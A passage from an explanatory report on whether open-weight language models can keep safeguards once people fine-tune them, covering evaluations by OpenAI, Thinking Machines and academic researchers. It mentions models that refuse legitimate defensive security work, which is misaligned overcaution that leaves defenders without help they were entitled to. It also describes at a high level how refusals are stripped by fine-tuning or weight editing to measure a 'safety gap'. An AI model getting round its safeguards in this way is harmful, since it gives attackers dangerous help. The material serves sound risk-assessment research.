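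Needless refusals are harder to count. The TAR model gave garbled answers to basic microbiology questions, which for a student is as bad as a refusal. Restrictions on served models can also block legitimate work. In *開放權重之爭* ("The dispute over open weights"), the blogger knightmare (2026) reports secondhand that Hugging Face turned to a Chinese open model while investigating a security incident, because commercial models couldn't distinguish its defensive work from an attack. If that account is right, the restrictions led a defender to use a model with fewer safeguards.

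### Accidental and deliberate removal

Honest users can remove a safeguard without meaning to. Rosati and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, which they call "safety", and use "security" for defence against deliberate attackers. Dombrowski and colleagues test for both, using the 51 harmful examples for deliberate removal and sets of 50 and 1,000 harmless examples for accidental removal. They point out that an honest user may then publish the weakened model or offer it as a service, which gives malicious people access to it.

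Modest barriers are more likely to withstand accidental removal than a deliberate attack. A company that fine-tunes a model for customer support usually picks standard settings and stops once the model works well enough. It has no reason to try 40 combinations of settings or study how the defence works. Test results are mixed, though. Data filtering withstood training on Wikipedia, but training on 100 harmless examples undid much of RepNoise's protection.

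Whether the critics are right that these barriers mislead people therefore depends partly on what the developer claims. Existing tests can support the claim that a barrier makes accidental removal less likely under certain conditions, but not the claim that a model is safe to publish because nobody will be able to remove the barrier.

### Deciding on release when safeguards may fail

Some developers avoid relying on barriers by testing how dangerous the model would be without them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. The extra cost of getting past TAR would make no difference to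 an attacker with that budget.

To imitate this attacker, they first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero while preserving its general ability. They then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. The biology version improved a great deal, partly because it no longer refused. It still scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, on all but one of the company's own biology tests. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" risk level, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Hacking ability hardly improved, and without hints no version solved any of the simulated network attacks.

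The researchers also compared gpt-oss with other open models and found that it might add slightly to the biological abilities already available. This probably overstates its lead, because they didn't give the other models the same training. However, a better attack might have produced a more dangerous model, since their training sets were fairly small, their tools were simple, and they didn't train the model on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

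OpenAI released the weights partly because of these results. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that hundreds of versions without safeguards have appeared since, so the assumption that people would remove the refusals was correct. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

Dombrowski and colleagues offer a cheaper test that any developer can run. They estimate a model's usable dangerous ability as

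accuracy on hazardous-knowledge questions × share of dangerous requests it answers

and call the increase after someone removes the safeguards the "safety gap". In the Llama 3 family, accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest model to 85% for the largest. Most of the original models answered fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, compared with up to 95% after removal. For a model with 85% accuracy, a rise from 4% to 95% would increase the product from 0.03 to 0.81. A developer who tested only the original would see almost no danger, and the gap grew with model size.

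The product doesn't directly measure danger. A model that knows no biology gets 25% of the multiple-choice questions right by guessing, so it would score 0.24 if it answered 95% of requests. Removing refusals by fine-tuning typically lowered the quality of ordinary answers by 10 to 30 points, but editing the weights directly removed them with almost no loss.

The AI company Thinking Machines followed a similar approach in 2026 for its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains that refusals can't count as a durable safeguard once people can customise a model. The company trained versions that comply with harmful requests and found that they gave no more help with weapons or hacking than existing open models. It also hired four outside organisations to test the models. For more capable models, it proposes widening access in stages,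 starting with vetted users and monitored services, including fine-tuning on the provider's machines. Thinking Machines sells such a fine-tuning service, so it has a commercial interest in that stage.

Neither company's decision depended on tamper resistance. The Singapore Consensus similarly holds that a worst-case assessment of open weights must consider malicious fine-tuning. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of rules and practices in several countries, found no commonly adopted standard for when or how to release the weights of advanced models. *Guardrails Under Test* calls for developers to test how well a model's refusals resist removal before publishing the model.

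Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in comparing each model only with those already available. If five successive releases each raise the best open model's score on a dangerous task by four points, each looks harmless by comparison, but together they raise it by 20. Developers therefore also need an absolute limit. If worst-case testing shows that a stripped model would exceed that limit, the developer cannot safely publish it unless a barrier can withstand the same well-funded attacker. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may eventually reach OpenAI's High level, and say developers may need approaches such as methods that block retraining for certain tasks.

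### Evidence about real attackers

Both sides make assumptions about people whom researchers have barely studied. *Guardrails Under Test* reports more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant. They involved at least 11 tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. The count of plots and attacks doesn't separate those that used ordinary models from those that used models with their restrictions removed. 10a Labs found 1,643 published programs that use or recommend uncensored models and classed 411 as explicitly malicious, but a published malicious program may never have harmed anyone.

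Case records would be more useful if investigators noted which model an offender used, whether anyone had altered it, and who had done so. If most offenders got help by lying to unaltered models, stronger barriers against retraining would have changed little. If they downloaded copies whose restrictions had already been removed, a barrier would have helped only by delaying the first such copy. The case for these barriers would be much stronger if investigators often found that people had tried and failed to retrain a protected model and then had not carried out an attack.

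Case records will always miss some people a barrier deterred, and court cases lag months or years behind the conduct. An experiment could fill part of the gap. Researchers could give volunteers with different levels of skill the same model with and without a barrier, restrict a harmless subject in place of a dangerous one, and record how many restore access to it within a fixed budget. They could then let the successful volunteers share their altered weights with the rest. If the barrier stopped most novices before sharing but almost none afterwards, its value would depend on keeping altered copies out of circulation.
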